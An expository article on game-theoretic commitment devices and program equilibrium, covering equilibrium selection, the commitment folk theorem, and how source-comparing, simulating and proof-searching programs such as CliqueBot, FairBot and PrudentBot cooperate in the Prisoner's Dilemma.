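# Equilibrium selection and the negotiation needed before a commitment device can bind

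## Conditional commitments and why they leave many equilibria

In game theory, a commitment device is anything that binds an agent to a future action and lets others verify that it is bound. A signed contract, a lawyer with irrevocable instructions, or a computer program that anyone may read before it runs can serve as one. A conditional commitment is a binding rule that makes an agent's action depend on what others have committed to. Such rules can make cooperation stable between parties who have no other reason to trust each other. However, they usually make many different outcomes stable, and the parties have to arrive at the same one before any device can help them. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

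Conditional commitments were studied long before the software that now illustrates them. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) trace the observation that a player can gain by limiting its own options to Thomas Schelling's work of the 1950s, and the study of conditional commitments to a 1971 book by Nigel Howard. Howard's model was complicated and found few applications. Simpler models followed in the 2000s and showed that conditional commitments can achieve a great deal but leave many equilibria possible.

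### Games, equilibria and efficiency

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs measure how much a player values an outcome, for whatever reason. A strategy is a plan for choosing an action, possibly at random. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse.

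An equilibrium need not be efficient. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version below, player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 gets one more point by defecting, whatever player 2 does. Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The same holds for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 1 point, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

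Suppose player 1 could bind itself to cooperate whatever player 2 does. Player 2 would then defect and collect 4, so player 1 has no reason to make that commitment. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, note that unconditional commitments help in some games, where ruling out a threat encourages the other side to cooperate, but that none leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 1 needs a commitment that makes its cooperation depend on player 2's.

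### Making one commitment depend on another

When two players each use an obvious conditional wording, such as "I cooperate if you cooperate", their commitments may be consistent with more than one outcome or with none. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give the example of two people planning a vacation. If each will go if and only if the other goes, their rules allow both to go or both to stay at home. If one will go if and only if the other goes, and the other will go if and only if the first stays at home, no outcome fits both rules. Kalai and colleagues find the same defect when two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, because no two prices are consistent with both advertisements.

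One remedy is to add a rule for the troublesome cases. Bastianello and Ismail count two conditional strategies as an agreement only if some outcome fits both and is at least as good for everyone as any other outcome that fits. Otherwise both players receive the worst payoff in the game. This works mathematically, but somebody has to apply the rule. They suggest a computer, a trusted third party, or a common understanding between the players of what to do when their conditions clash, such as tossing a coin. The players must have such an understanding before they commit.

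Kalai and colleagues avoid the circle differently, by making each device respond to the other player's device rather than to the action it produces. Any pair of devices then yields exactly one pair of actions. Their example is a divorce settlement with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each spouse may hire a lawyer and the lawyers know each other's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates if the other spouse has also hired a flexible lawyer and is aggressive otherwise.

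With the payoffs in the table above, two spouses with flexible lawyers get 3 each. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or who turns up without one, faces an aggressive opponent and gets at most 1. Hiring a flexible lawyer is therefore the best reply to a flexible lawyer, and cooperation is stable even if the spouses play only once. Each spouse in effect commits to "I cooperate if you have bound yourself to cooperate on the same terms", which exposes neither to exploitation.

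Moshe Tennenholtz had given this idea a computational form a few years earlier, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In a program game, each player submits a computer program, which can read the other players' programs before it chooses an action in the original interaction, called the base game. A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no player gains by switching to another program alone. Tennenholtz proved that the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate, because each submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts the weights of an AI model, company bylaws and government constitutions as programs, alongside ordinary code. What matters for the theory is that the other players can inspect the program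 and that it determines the action.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. A player may submit a program that ignores its input and defects, and the best reply to such a program is also to defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium of the base game that involves no lotteries is also a program equilibrium. The ability to read programs therefore adds new equilibria without removing these.

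### The commitment folk theorem

In 2010, Kalai and colleagues proved a "folk theorem" about how many equilibria conditional commitments add. The name comes from the folk theorems about repeated games, which many people in the field knew in some form before anyone wrote them down. In a repeated game, players can keep to almost any arrangement by threatening to punish departures in later rounds. Conditional commitments let players keep to almost any arrangement in a game with a single round.

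A pair of payoffs is *feasible* if some lottery over the combinations of actions produces it on average. It is *individually rational* if each player gets at least its min-max value, the most it can get when the other player acts to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that value is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least 1 and an opponent who defects can prevent it from getting more.

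The theorem is that for any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a set of commitment devices such that every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs arises at some Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing devices. The same set works for all of these payoff pairs. The devices are also voluntary, in that each player can still choose to play the base game without committing, and the other player's device cannot detect in advance which action such a player has picked.

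Kalai and colleagues prove this by building the devices. Each one has three parts:

- a target, which encodes a lottery over combinations of actions;
- a number between 0 and 1;
- a fallback action.

If both players name the same target, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum as the random draw for the lottery. If the targets differ, or if either player has opted out, each player plays their fallback action.

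Any target that gives both players at least their min-max values can be reached in equilibrium. Both players name that target, choose their numbers uniformly at random, and choose a fallback that holds the other player to its min-max value, which may itself require a random choice. Neither player can rig the lottery, because adding a fixed number to a uniformly random one and keeping only the fractional part gives another uniformly random number. A player who names a different target faces the other player's fallback and gets at most its min-max value, so it gains nothing.

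In some games, most of the gains depend on the shared lottery. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which two players either fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If both relinquish, they get nothing. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Tennenholtz's version of the theorem covers only payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently. The best symmetric result they can reach that way is an average of 3.125 each, when each fights with probability 5/8. If a single draw decides which of them relinquishes, they average 5 each.

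The parties can make the random draw themselves, without an outside referee. In another of the paper's examples, two parties dispute an indivisible item and sign a contract under which each submits a sealed envelope containing a 1 or a 2. One party gets the item if the numbers match, and the other gets it if they differ. Either party can guarantee itself an even chance by choosing its number at random, whatever the other writes.

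### How much the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves open

Under the folk theorem, any average payoffs that the four cells of the Prisoner's Dilemma can produce are equilibrium payoffs, as long as both players get at least 1. These include many efficient outcomes that give the players very different shares, although people usually present the game as having one good outcome that the players fail to reach.

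Mutual cooperation gives each player 3. A contract could instead have both cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise have player 1 defect while player 2 still cooperates. Player 1 then gets 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − *p*, and player 2 gets 3*p*. Lowering *p* hurts player 2 three times as much as it helps player 1, but the result stays efficient because no other lottery gives one of them more without giving the other less. Player 2 can secure 1 by defecting, so the contract holds as long as 3*p* is at least 1. At *p* = 1/3, player 2 gets exactly 1 and player 1 gets 11/3, or about 3.67.

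The mirror-image contracts favour player 2 and push player 1 down to 1. Along the efficient edge, then, player 1 can receive anything from 1 to about 3.67:

| Contract | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to player 1 | 3.67 | 1 |
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Most favourable to player 2 | 1 | 3.67 |

Every contract on this edge is an equilibrium for the same reason. If player 2 declines to sign the lopsided contract in the first row, player 1's device defects and player 2 gets at most 1, so player 2 is indifferent about signing. Under any slightly less lopsided contract, player 2 does strictly better by signing. These outcomes do not need a shared lottery, since only one player randomises in each contract, and Tennenholtz's theorem covers them too.

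In this table, the players will probably choose 3 each. Mutual cooperation is symmetric and simple, and it is the only efficient outcome that improves on mutual defection for both players without a lottery. These are reasons to expect two people to converge on it, but they come from outside the theorem, which applies equally to all the contracts. They also depend on the example. In the fight-or-relinquish game, every efficient outcome that both players prefer to fighting needs a lottery, and the players must agree on its odds. Even in this table, "3 each" is equal only in appearance, because each player's payoffs measure that player's preferences on a separate scale. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by ten would turn "3 each" into 3 and 30 without changing the strategic situation.

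Adding players can widen the range further. Bastianello and Ismail point out that with four or more players, if the penalty for clashing conditions is the worst payoff in the game, every combination of actions is an equilibrium outcome, including those that are terrible for everyone. This is because no single player can create a new agreement by departing from the arrangement.

### Enforcement and selection

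Enforcement means ensuring that nobody gains by departing from an arrangement once the parties share it, while selection concerns which arrangement they will come to share and how. The commitment folk theorem shows that commitment devices can enforce every acceptable arrangement, but this enlarges the selection problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, adding the devices increases the number of equilibria from one to a continuum.

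Suppose player 1 submits a device whose target gives 3.5 to player 1 and 1.5 to player 2, and player 2 submits one with these payoffs reversed. Both targets are efficient, and each would be stable if both players had named it. Since the targets differ, both devices fall back on defection and both players get 1. The devices check only whether the targets match, so an honest disagreement over shares triggers the same punishment as an attempted betrayal.

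DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) call this miscoordination in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each player uses a strategy that belongs to some efficient equilibrium, but the strategies together do not form one. Either player would have done better by signing the other's contract and taking 1.5, but finds this out too late. DiGiovanni et al. observe that researchers on program games have concentrated on which equilibria exist and have not studied failures to reach one.

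Kalai and colleagues illustrate the gap with a buyer and a seller in a real estate office that stocks a very large number of contracts. A sale goes through only if both sign the same one. If the sale benefits both sides, there are many contracts that each would sign if the other did. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine that the buyer and seller would pick the same contract without communicating.

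The LessWrong essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* takes a similar view of everyday cooperation. A Stag Hunt is a game in which cooperation is stable if both players expect it, and a Schelling problem is one in which people must converge on one of several acceptable options. On this account, what looks like a failure of trust is often a failure to settle on one equilibrium. The folk theorem shows that this description fits any Prisoner's Dilemma to which the players can add a rich enough set of commitment devices, but showing that it fits most real conflicts would take evidence about actual cases.

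Selection is easier when players have fewer devices to choose from. In the divorce example, a flexible lawyer is never a worse choice than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does, so there is hardly any selection problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may be desirable to design sets of devices that support only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. Whoever designs the set then makes the selection that the players would otherwise have to make. If the players design it themselves, they face the same selection problem at the design stage.

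Zhu and colleagues instead include the earlier step in the game. Each artificial agent proposes an action it would take, sees the others' proposals, and then decides whether to commit. The proposals bind only if every agent commits; otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely. The agents learn what to propose and when to commit by trial and error, taking into account how a proposal affects the others' willingness to commit. Their shared history in training determines which equilibrium they reach.

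A party may also reject an arrangement because it expects to do better without one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, nearly everyone agrees that the alternative to a contract is mutual defection. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, contrast this with Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and a collision is the worst result for both. In their example, a player who dares while the other swerves gets 5. If both players expect to be that player, a contract would have to offer each of them at least 5 to look attractive, but no outcome gives them payoffs that add up to 10. A folk theorem still guarantees that any efficient and individually rational contract would hold once signed, but the players will not sign one because they disagree about what would happen without it.

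### What the parties may have to settle first

The cases so far suggest that parties may need to match on several things before a device can bind them. One is a text or protocol. Tennenholtz's players write in an "agreed-upon programming language", and the proof by Kalai and colleagues requires a numbering of the possible outcomes that all players know in advance. Two players who both want mutual cooperation but number the outcomes differently would submit different codes for it and end up defecting. If their programs cooperate only after proving that the other will cooperate, the parties may also need a shared proof system, meaning a formal language with axioms and rules of inference in which both programs can search for a proof. The parties may also need to settle on a split of the gains, such as a point between 1 and 3.67.

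These choices differ in whether the parties' interests conflict. In a pure coordination problem, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on or how to number the outcomes, the players must match but do not care how. In a bargaining problem, such as the split, the players prefer different efficient outcomes and lose if they fail to agree. Theorists have proposed several standards for resolving bargaining problems, known as bargaining solutions. The difference affects what talking can achieve, because a player with no stake in the numbering has no reason to mislead others about which one it will use, while a player who wants 3.5 has a motive to claim that it will accept nothing less.

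The two kinds of problem can arise together. In the construction by Kalai and colleagues, the target that both devices must match also specifies who gets what, so the players cannot agree on the text and leave the split for later. A choice of wording or format that looks like pure coordination may therefore affect how the gains are divided, and a party that notices this will start to bargain over the wording.

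Parties may not need to communicate to settle on an equilibrium, although the real estate office example suggests they do. Two players might choose the same one without talking because it stands out to both of them, as what Schelling called a focal point, or because they share a designer or a history. Without these, Kalai and colleagues rely on cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind no one. They think cheap talk makes it "fairly likely" that a buyer and seller will sign the same contract, as people do in ordinary life. They add that if players have to create their own devices, studying commitment may raise questions about how a vocabulary for communicating commitments evolves.

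But a buyer and seller in ordinary life already share a language, recognise each other as parties to a possible deal, and mostly assume that the other means what they propose. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that people cannot communicate without presuppositions of this sort. A commitment device is supposed to work between parties who do not trust each other. If they can choose one only by talking, how much must they already assume about each other before anything binds them?

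## Agreeing on a text when programs compare source code

In the oldest construction for program games, two parties must share every character of a file before they can cooperate. Each player submits a program that compares the other player's source code with its own:

```
if other_program == my_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Researchers call this program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within the clique of programs identical to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues credit it to Preston McAfee, who described it in 1984. J. V. Howard (not Nigel Howard, who wrote the 1971 book) took up the same idea in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). Tennenholtz later built a general theory on this idea, starting from John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

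CliqueBot needs access to its own text, which a variable supplies in Tennenholtz's version. According to *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013), Howard did without such a variable in a BASIC program that prints "Same Program" when it receives an exact copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise. In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, Nakayama (2000) derives the existence of such programs from a theorem in computability theory, which guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in any computable way.

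### Why two copies are in equilibrium

Suppose player 2 has submitted CliqueBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section. If player 1 submits an exact copy, both comparisons succeed, both programs cooperate and player 1 gets 3. If player 1 submits any other text, player 2's program defects, and player 1 gets 1 if its own program defects or 0 if it cooperates. The exact copy is therefore player 1's only best reply. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for player 2, and neither can gain by switching programs alone.

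CliqueBot only has to compare two files, a simple operation that always finishes, so this argument doesn't depend on trust or on predicting what an unfamiliar program will do. CliqueBot is also safe to submit, because it defects against everything except its own copy and so never gets a payoff below 1.

### How small differences break it

Suppose two authors want mutual cooperation and know about CliqueBot. One calls the variable `other_program` and the other calls it `opponent`. Each program would cooperate with a copy of itself, but their texts differ, so both defect and each author gets 1. Howard noticed that even extra spaces turn a program into a different "type" of player, although in most languages they don't change what the program does. Authors who choose different programming languages have no chance of a match.

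In effect, the authors are playing a game in which each chooses a text:

| | Player 2 submits text A | Player 2 submits text B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 submits text A | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 submits text B | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the two authors have chosen different texts, either would gain by switching alone, but if both switch at once, their texts still differ. A chance match becomes very unlikely as the number of possible texts grows. For example, a file with ten optional spaces has 1,024 versions. If each author decides at random whether to include each space, they match on average once in 1,024 attempts and average about 1.002 points each.

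Some mismatches leave one player worse off than mutual defection would. Nakayama considers a program that contains a coded description of its own text and cooperates only with that text. Suppose player 2 submits the original, and player 1 submits a version with one redundant instruction added at the end. The edited version still computes the same function, so it cooperates with the original. The original defects because the edited text doesn't match the stored description. Player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 4. Nakayama calls the edited program self-sacrificing. A programmer who tidied up an agreed file without updating the stored description would produce one by accident.

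### What the authors must share, and how they might come to share it

The players' files match only if they use the same language, wording and layout. Tennenholtz's programs run on a shared computing device, but sharing a device does not determine what the players write. Each player must also expect the other to submit the same text. Knowing text A does not help player 1 if she expects player 2 to submit text B.

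A published standard could provide both. If everyone knows of a single official file, each player can download it and expect the others to do the same. This stops working once there are two official files, or a version 1.1 that only some players have installed. The publisher also chooses the outcome, as happens with a designed set of devices.

Players can have matching programs without any contact if both use unmodified copies of one developer's program. This helps only players who happen to use the same developer, and any later edit can undo the match.

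The players could also talk beforehand. One could send the other a file and propose that both submit it. If each expects the other to submit the file, submitting it is their best reply, so neither has a reason to deviate. They still need a way to communicate and enough common language to understand the proposal.

### Choosing a language and choosing an outcome

To agree on a text, the players must agree on both a language and an outcome. Suppose there are two programming languages and two contracts, one worth 3.5 to player 1 and 1.5 to player 2, and the other the reverse. The players can write each contract in either language, which makes four possible texts. If they submit the same text, they get that contract's payoffs. If their texts differ in language, contract or both, each gets 1.

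Choosing a language here is a pure coordination problem, so a player loses nothing by accepting the other's suggestion. The players must bargain over the contract, however, because each gets 2 points less under the other's preferred contract than under its own. The programs cannot distinguish a mismatch in spacing from a deliberate demand for a larger share, and they defect in both cases.

The choice of language can also affect the bargaining. A language without random numbers rules out the lopsided contracts, which need a lottery, and leaves mutual cooperation. A player who hopes for 3.5 therefore has a reason to hold out for a language with random numbers, even if it claims its reasons are technical. Van der Hoek and colleagues ask how the choice of language affects which equilibria players can reach, but leave the question to future work.

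### Agreeing on the game

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that players also seem to need some commitment to the game itself. Their example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ. One player's gain is the other's loss, so they have nothing to cooperate on. Sun and colleagues point out that if the row player submits a naive matching program, the column player's program could exploit it.

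Suppose the row player's program in Matching Pennies shows heads to an exact copy of itself and tails to any other program. The column player can submit a different program that shows heads and win every time. The row player could have secured an even chance of winning by tossing a coin. Defecting against an unfamiliar program is safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it guarantees at least 1, but neither heads nor tails offers such a guarantee in Matching Pennies.

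This is a good objection to copying CliqueBot's design from one game into another, but not to the more general construction by Kalai and colleagues, where the fallback can be random. Still, a fallback protects a player only if its author has the payoffs right, so two authors who agree on every character of a file can still get a bad result if they are mistaken about the game.

Identical programs can also receive different inputs. Sun and colleagues describe two cars at an intersection that inspect each other's programs and follow a common signal. When the signal tells one car to proceed with caution and the other to stop, the cautious car gets a payoff of 6 but would get 7 by driving fast. If it misreads the signal as permission to drive fast, it gets the extra point, perhaps without any change to its program. So the players need both a shared text and some assurance that their programs receive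 the same information.

### Accepting texts that are not identical

An obvious repair is to ignore differences that do not matter. Nakayama does this with a "kinship" relation. Two programs are kin if both can be made from the same original program by adding to its end any number of instructions from a fixed list of redundant ones, which have no effect on what the program does. A computer can check this by stripping off the additions. Nakayama proves that some programs cooperate with all their kin and defect against all other programs.

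Kinship recognition means programmers don't have to match every detail of their code, but they still need a common ancestor and a common list of what to ignore. Kinship-recognising programs from different families defect against each other, even though both are designed to find the same sort of partner. Two programs would also defect against each other if one ignored spaces and the other ignored comments.

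A program that cooperates with anything that behaves as it does would be better, but no procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. Nakayama shows that a program cannot even reliably tell whether its opponent is a kinship-recogniser under the same relation. This is harder, in a precise sense, than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish running.

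DiGiovanni and colleagues assume, as an idealisation, that players can check whether a program follows some template. The rest of the text can then vary, so two players can submit different demands and still recognise each other's programs as the same kind of device. This makes agreement easier because the players don't have to settle the whole text in advance, but both must know the template.

### Conditions that refer to each other

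Van der Hoek and colleagues let a program set conditions on what the other player does rather than on how that player's program is written. To keep these conditions checkable, they replace ordinary programs with decision trees. Each branch carries a condition on the players' actions, possibly including future ones. They call an outcome *coherent* if every action in it satisfies the condition attached to that action.

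Wording then matters much less. If player 1 writes "I cooperate if and only if you cooperate" and player 2 expresses the same condition as a double negative, mutual cooperation is still consistent with both rules. But so is mutual defection, just as both people in the vacation example could stay at home. Even identical rules therefore don't determine the players' actions, whereas matching texts did with CliqueBot. Van der Hoek and colleagues find the same result in a group where each member votes yes if and only if everyone votes yes, since a unanimous yes and a unanimous no are both consistent with that rule.

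Depending on the players' rules, a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can have anywhere from zero to four coherent outcomes. There are none if player 1's rule is to cooperate exactly when it defects. All four are coherent if each player's rule is to cooperate exactly when it cooperates, since any action satisfies that rule. In larger games, deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Coherence also doesn't depend on payoffs, so it gives no reason to choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

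The rule that Bastianello and Ismail use does take payoffs into account, so two players who each cooperate if and only if the other does end up cooperating. This resolves the ambiguity when the players' interests agree, but not when they conflict. In the fight-or-relinquish game from the previous section, suppose each player's rule is to fight if and only if the other relinquishes. Two outcomes fit both rules, and each gives 10 to one player and 0 to the other. The players prefer different outcomes, so the rules count as a disagreement.

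Both players then get the worst payoff in the game, which is 0 here. Bastianello and Ismail also study an alternative that gives each player the average over the outcomes that fit, which is 5 here. If no outcome fits, they average over the outcomes that the players' separate rules produce. They prove that every two-player game has an equilibrium without randomisation under this averaging rule. But neither way of handling disagreements makes these strategies stable. A player who switches to fighting unconditionally gets 10 as long as the other keeps its rule, and if both switch they get 2 each. The players also have to settle in advance how disagreements are handled, since this decides whether they get 0 or 5 each in a clash.

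### Running the other program

A program can also find out what another program does by running it. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability without simulating anything, and otherwise simulates the other player's program and copies its action. Because each level of simulation has some chance of stopping, the process eventually ends.

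Suppose the probability of cooperating outright is 10%. An opponent that always defects gets 4 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.3, while one that always cooperates gets 3. Two programmers can write this program with different variable names, layouts and even different small probabilities, and their programs will still cooperate. The programmers no longer need to agree on a text, although each program must be able to run the other. They also need to mean the same thing by "cooperate", since a program that copies actions must match each of the other player's actions to one of its own.

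*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) proves that simulation-based programs, unlike programs that compare texts, cannot attain every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem without shared randomness, meaning random numbers that both programs can see. Players who want the remaining outcomes can go back to matching their texts or arrange a common source of random numbers before they submit their programs.

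## Agreeing on a proof system when programs search for proofs

Two programs can cooperate without comparing their texts if each can prove how the other will behave. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. FairBot searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms and rules for reasoning about whole numbers. A fixed code can turn any program or proof into a number, so statements about numbers can express claims such as "program 1 cooperates with program 2".

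Nobody could run FairBot as defined, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version with a limit on the length of the proofs it considers. They call it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. It goes through every string of up to *k* characters in alphabetical order and checks whether the string is a valid proof:

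```
if proof_search(k, "my opponent cooperates with me"):
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

DupocBot is safe to submit if its proof system is *sound*, meaning it proves only true statements. If the opponent is going to defect, there is no proof that it will cooperate, so DupocBot defects too. Like CliqueBot, DupocBot never gets the lone cooperator's payoff of 0.

### Why two such programs cooperate

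When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to wait for proof that the other will move first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about the version of this case with limited proof length. All of them either predicted the wrong outcome or gave an invalid argument for the right one. They usually predicted that both searches would run to their limits and both programs would defect.

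They cooperate if the limits are large enough, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if any proof system that includes Peano Arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can also prove P.

A sound proof system can prove the quoted conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the conditional seems like something a good system should be able to prove for every P, including false ones. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If the system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", Löb's theorem would give a proof of the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

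For two FairBots, the conditional follows from their code. Let A be the statement that program 1 cooperates with program 2, and B the statement that program 2 cooperates with program 1. Barasz and colleagues argue as follows:

1. If there is a proof of B, program 1 will find it and cooperate, so A is true. Likewise, a proof of A makes B true. The proof system can establish both facts by examining the code.
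2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each part, and by step 1 both A and B would then be true.
3. The system can therefore prove "if there is a proof of 'A and B', then A and B are true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates.

Neither program has to move first or reconstruct the other's search. The proof uses only what each program would do if its search succeeded.

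Löb's theorem depends on a self-referential sentence L, constructed to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then both programs cooperate". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove both L and that L is provable, and from these it can prove that both programs cooperate. By step 3, they do cooperate. This reasoning shows that if L is provable, both programs cooperate. That statement is equivalent to L, so the reasoning proves L. L is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

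Two rules of the form "I cooperate if and only if you do" are consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, and defects if it finds none. This dependence on proof determines which of the two outcomes occurs.

If finding a proof triggers defection instead, the result is reversed. CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", searches for a proof that its opponent will defect and cooperates if it finds none. By the same argument with the actions exchanged, two CupodBots with large enough limits each prove that the other will defect. They get 1 point each, while two DupocBots would get 3 each, even though CupodBot looks like the more trusting design.

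### What the authors no longer have to match

Cooperation between programs that search for proofs doesn't depend on variable names, spacing or programming language. Arithmetic can represent any computation, so a proof can be about a program written in any language.

The search limits can differ too. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and he gives each program some extra proof length for opponents with longer code. He proves that for any two fair designs of this kind, the programs cooperate whenever both limits exceed some threshold. One author could choose a limit of a billion characters and the other a trillion, as long as both are above the threshold.

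Even the rule for cooperating can vary. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, compares DupocBot with three other designs:

- CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's.
- PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.
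- The ε-grounded FairBot is his 2018 simulation program, named after its small probability ε of cooperating outright.

He proves that any two of these four designs cooperate with each other, subject to a condition on PrudentBot's settings, and that every such pair is an equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Two authors who have never been in contact could therefore pick different designs from the four and still get 3 points each. The proofs do not account for limits on proof length, which matter for PrudentBot.

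### Using different proof systems

The two programs don't need the same axioms. Barasz and colleagues remark that it is enough for the two systems to share a core. Löb's theorem must hold for the core, everything provable in the core must be provable in both systems, and the core must be able to prove that both systems include it in this way. They don't write out a proof, but the four steps above still work, because a proof in the core counts as a proof for both programs and the whole argument can be carried out in the core.

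The proof systems may even contradict each other. In Barasz and colleagues' example, one FairBot uses Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, while the other uses Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom that it is inconsistent. The two FairBots cooperate because the proof they need uses neither extra axiom.

Each author relies on her own proof system for protection, and a system with false axioms can fail to protect her. Suppose an opponent cooperates only if Peano Arithmetic contains a contradiction. Assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, this opponent always defects. But a FairBot whose axioms include the inconsistency of Peano Arithmetic would "prove" that the opponent cooperates, so it would cooperate and get 0.

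A program can't prove that its opponent cooperates when the opponent actually defects, if the opponent always finishes running and the program's proof system is consistent and includes Peano Arithmetic. Peano Arithmetic can prove the defection by tracing the computation step by step, so a system that also proved cooperation would contradict itself. An author whose opponents limit the length of the proofs they search therefore only has to believe that her own system is consistent, and doesn't need to trust the other author's system.

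These results on differing systems concern idealised programs with unlimited searches. Critch's theorem for length-limited programs and the work of Duclaux and colleagues both use a single proof system, so neither covers limited searches in different systems. A proof that is short in one system could be long in another, so a usable result would have to bound the difference. Barasz and colleagues' conditions also do not cover two systems that have no suitable core in common.

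The programmers have little reason to disagree about which proof system to use, because two FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma get 3 each whichever system they use. This makes the choice close to a pure coordination problem with many acceptable combinations. But each program needs an accurate description of the other. Critch and colleagues assume a function that correctly checks proofs about any opponent's source code, and it is the only function they don't write out. If that function handled the opponent's programming language incorrectly, the program could prove a true statement about the wrong computation.

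### How long the searches must be

A limit on proof length can easily be too small. Critch and colleagues consider CupodBot with a limit of ten characters against a program that always defects. The defection is obvious from the opponent's code, but a proof of it takes more than ten characters to write down, so CupodBot finds none, cooperates and gets 0. They estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough for this proof in any reasonable system.

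DupocBot fails more safely. Suppose one DupocBot has a limit of ten characters and the other a limit of a billion. The program with the lower limit finds no proof, so it defects. The other program can't find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, because the opponent won't, so it defects too and both players get 1. Neither author can make up for the other's low limit by raising her own.

Since the search limit has no upper bound, the authors don't have to agree on a number as long as both choose large ones. But Critch's theorem shows that a threshold exists without giving its size. Checking every string is also infeasible in practice, since an alphabet of 100 symbols already gives 10^20 strings of ten characters. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for programs that search more cleverly. Both programs' search methods would then have to be good enough to find the proof of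 mutual cooperation, and an author can't check this by comparing axioms or limits.

PrudentBot creates a harder problem because it has to prove that a search fails. It is designed to defect against programs that cooperate unconditionally, against which FairBot cooperates and gets 3 when it could have had 4. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot would defect against a program that always defects, and FairBot does so only because it searches for a proof that the program will cooperate and finds none.

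Peano Arithmetic can't prove that any of its own unlimited proof searches will fail. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that some statement is unprovable would also show that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, points out that Gödel's theorem is Löb's theorem applied to a contradiction. PrudentBot therefore runs its second check in a stronger system, which adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Barasz and colleagues prove that, with this addition, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

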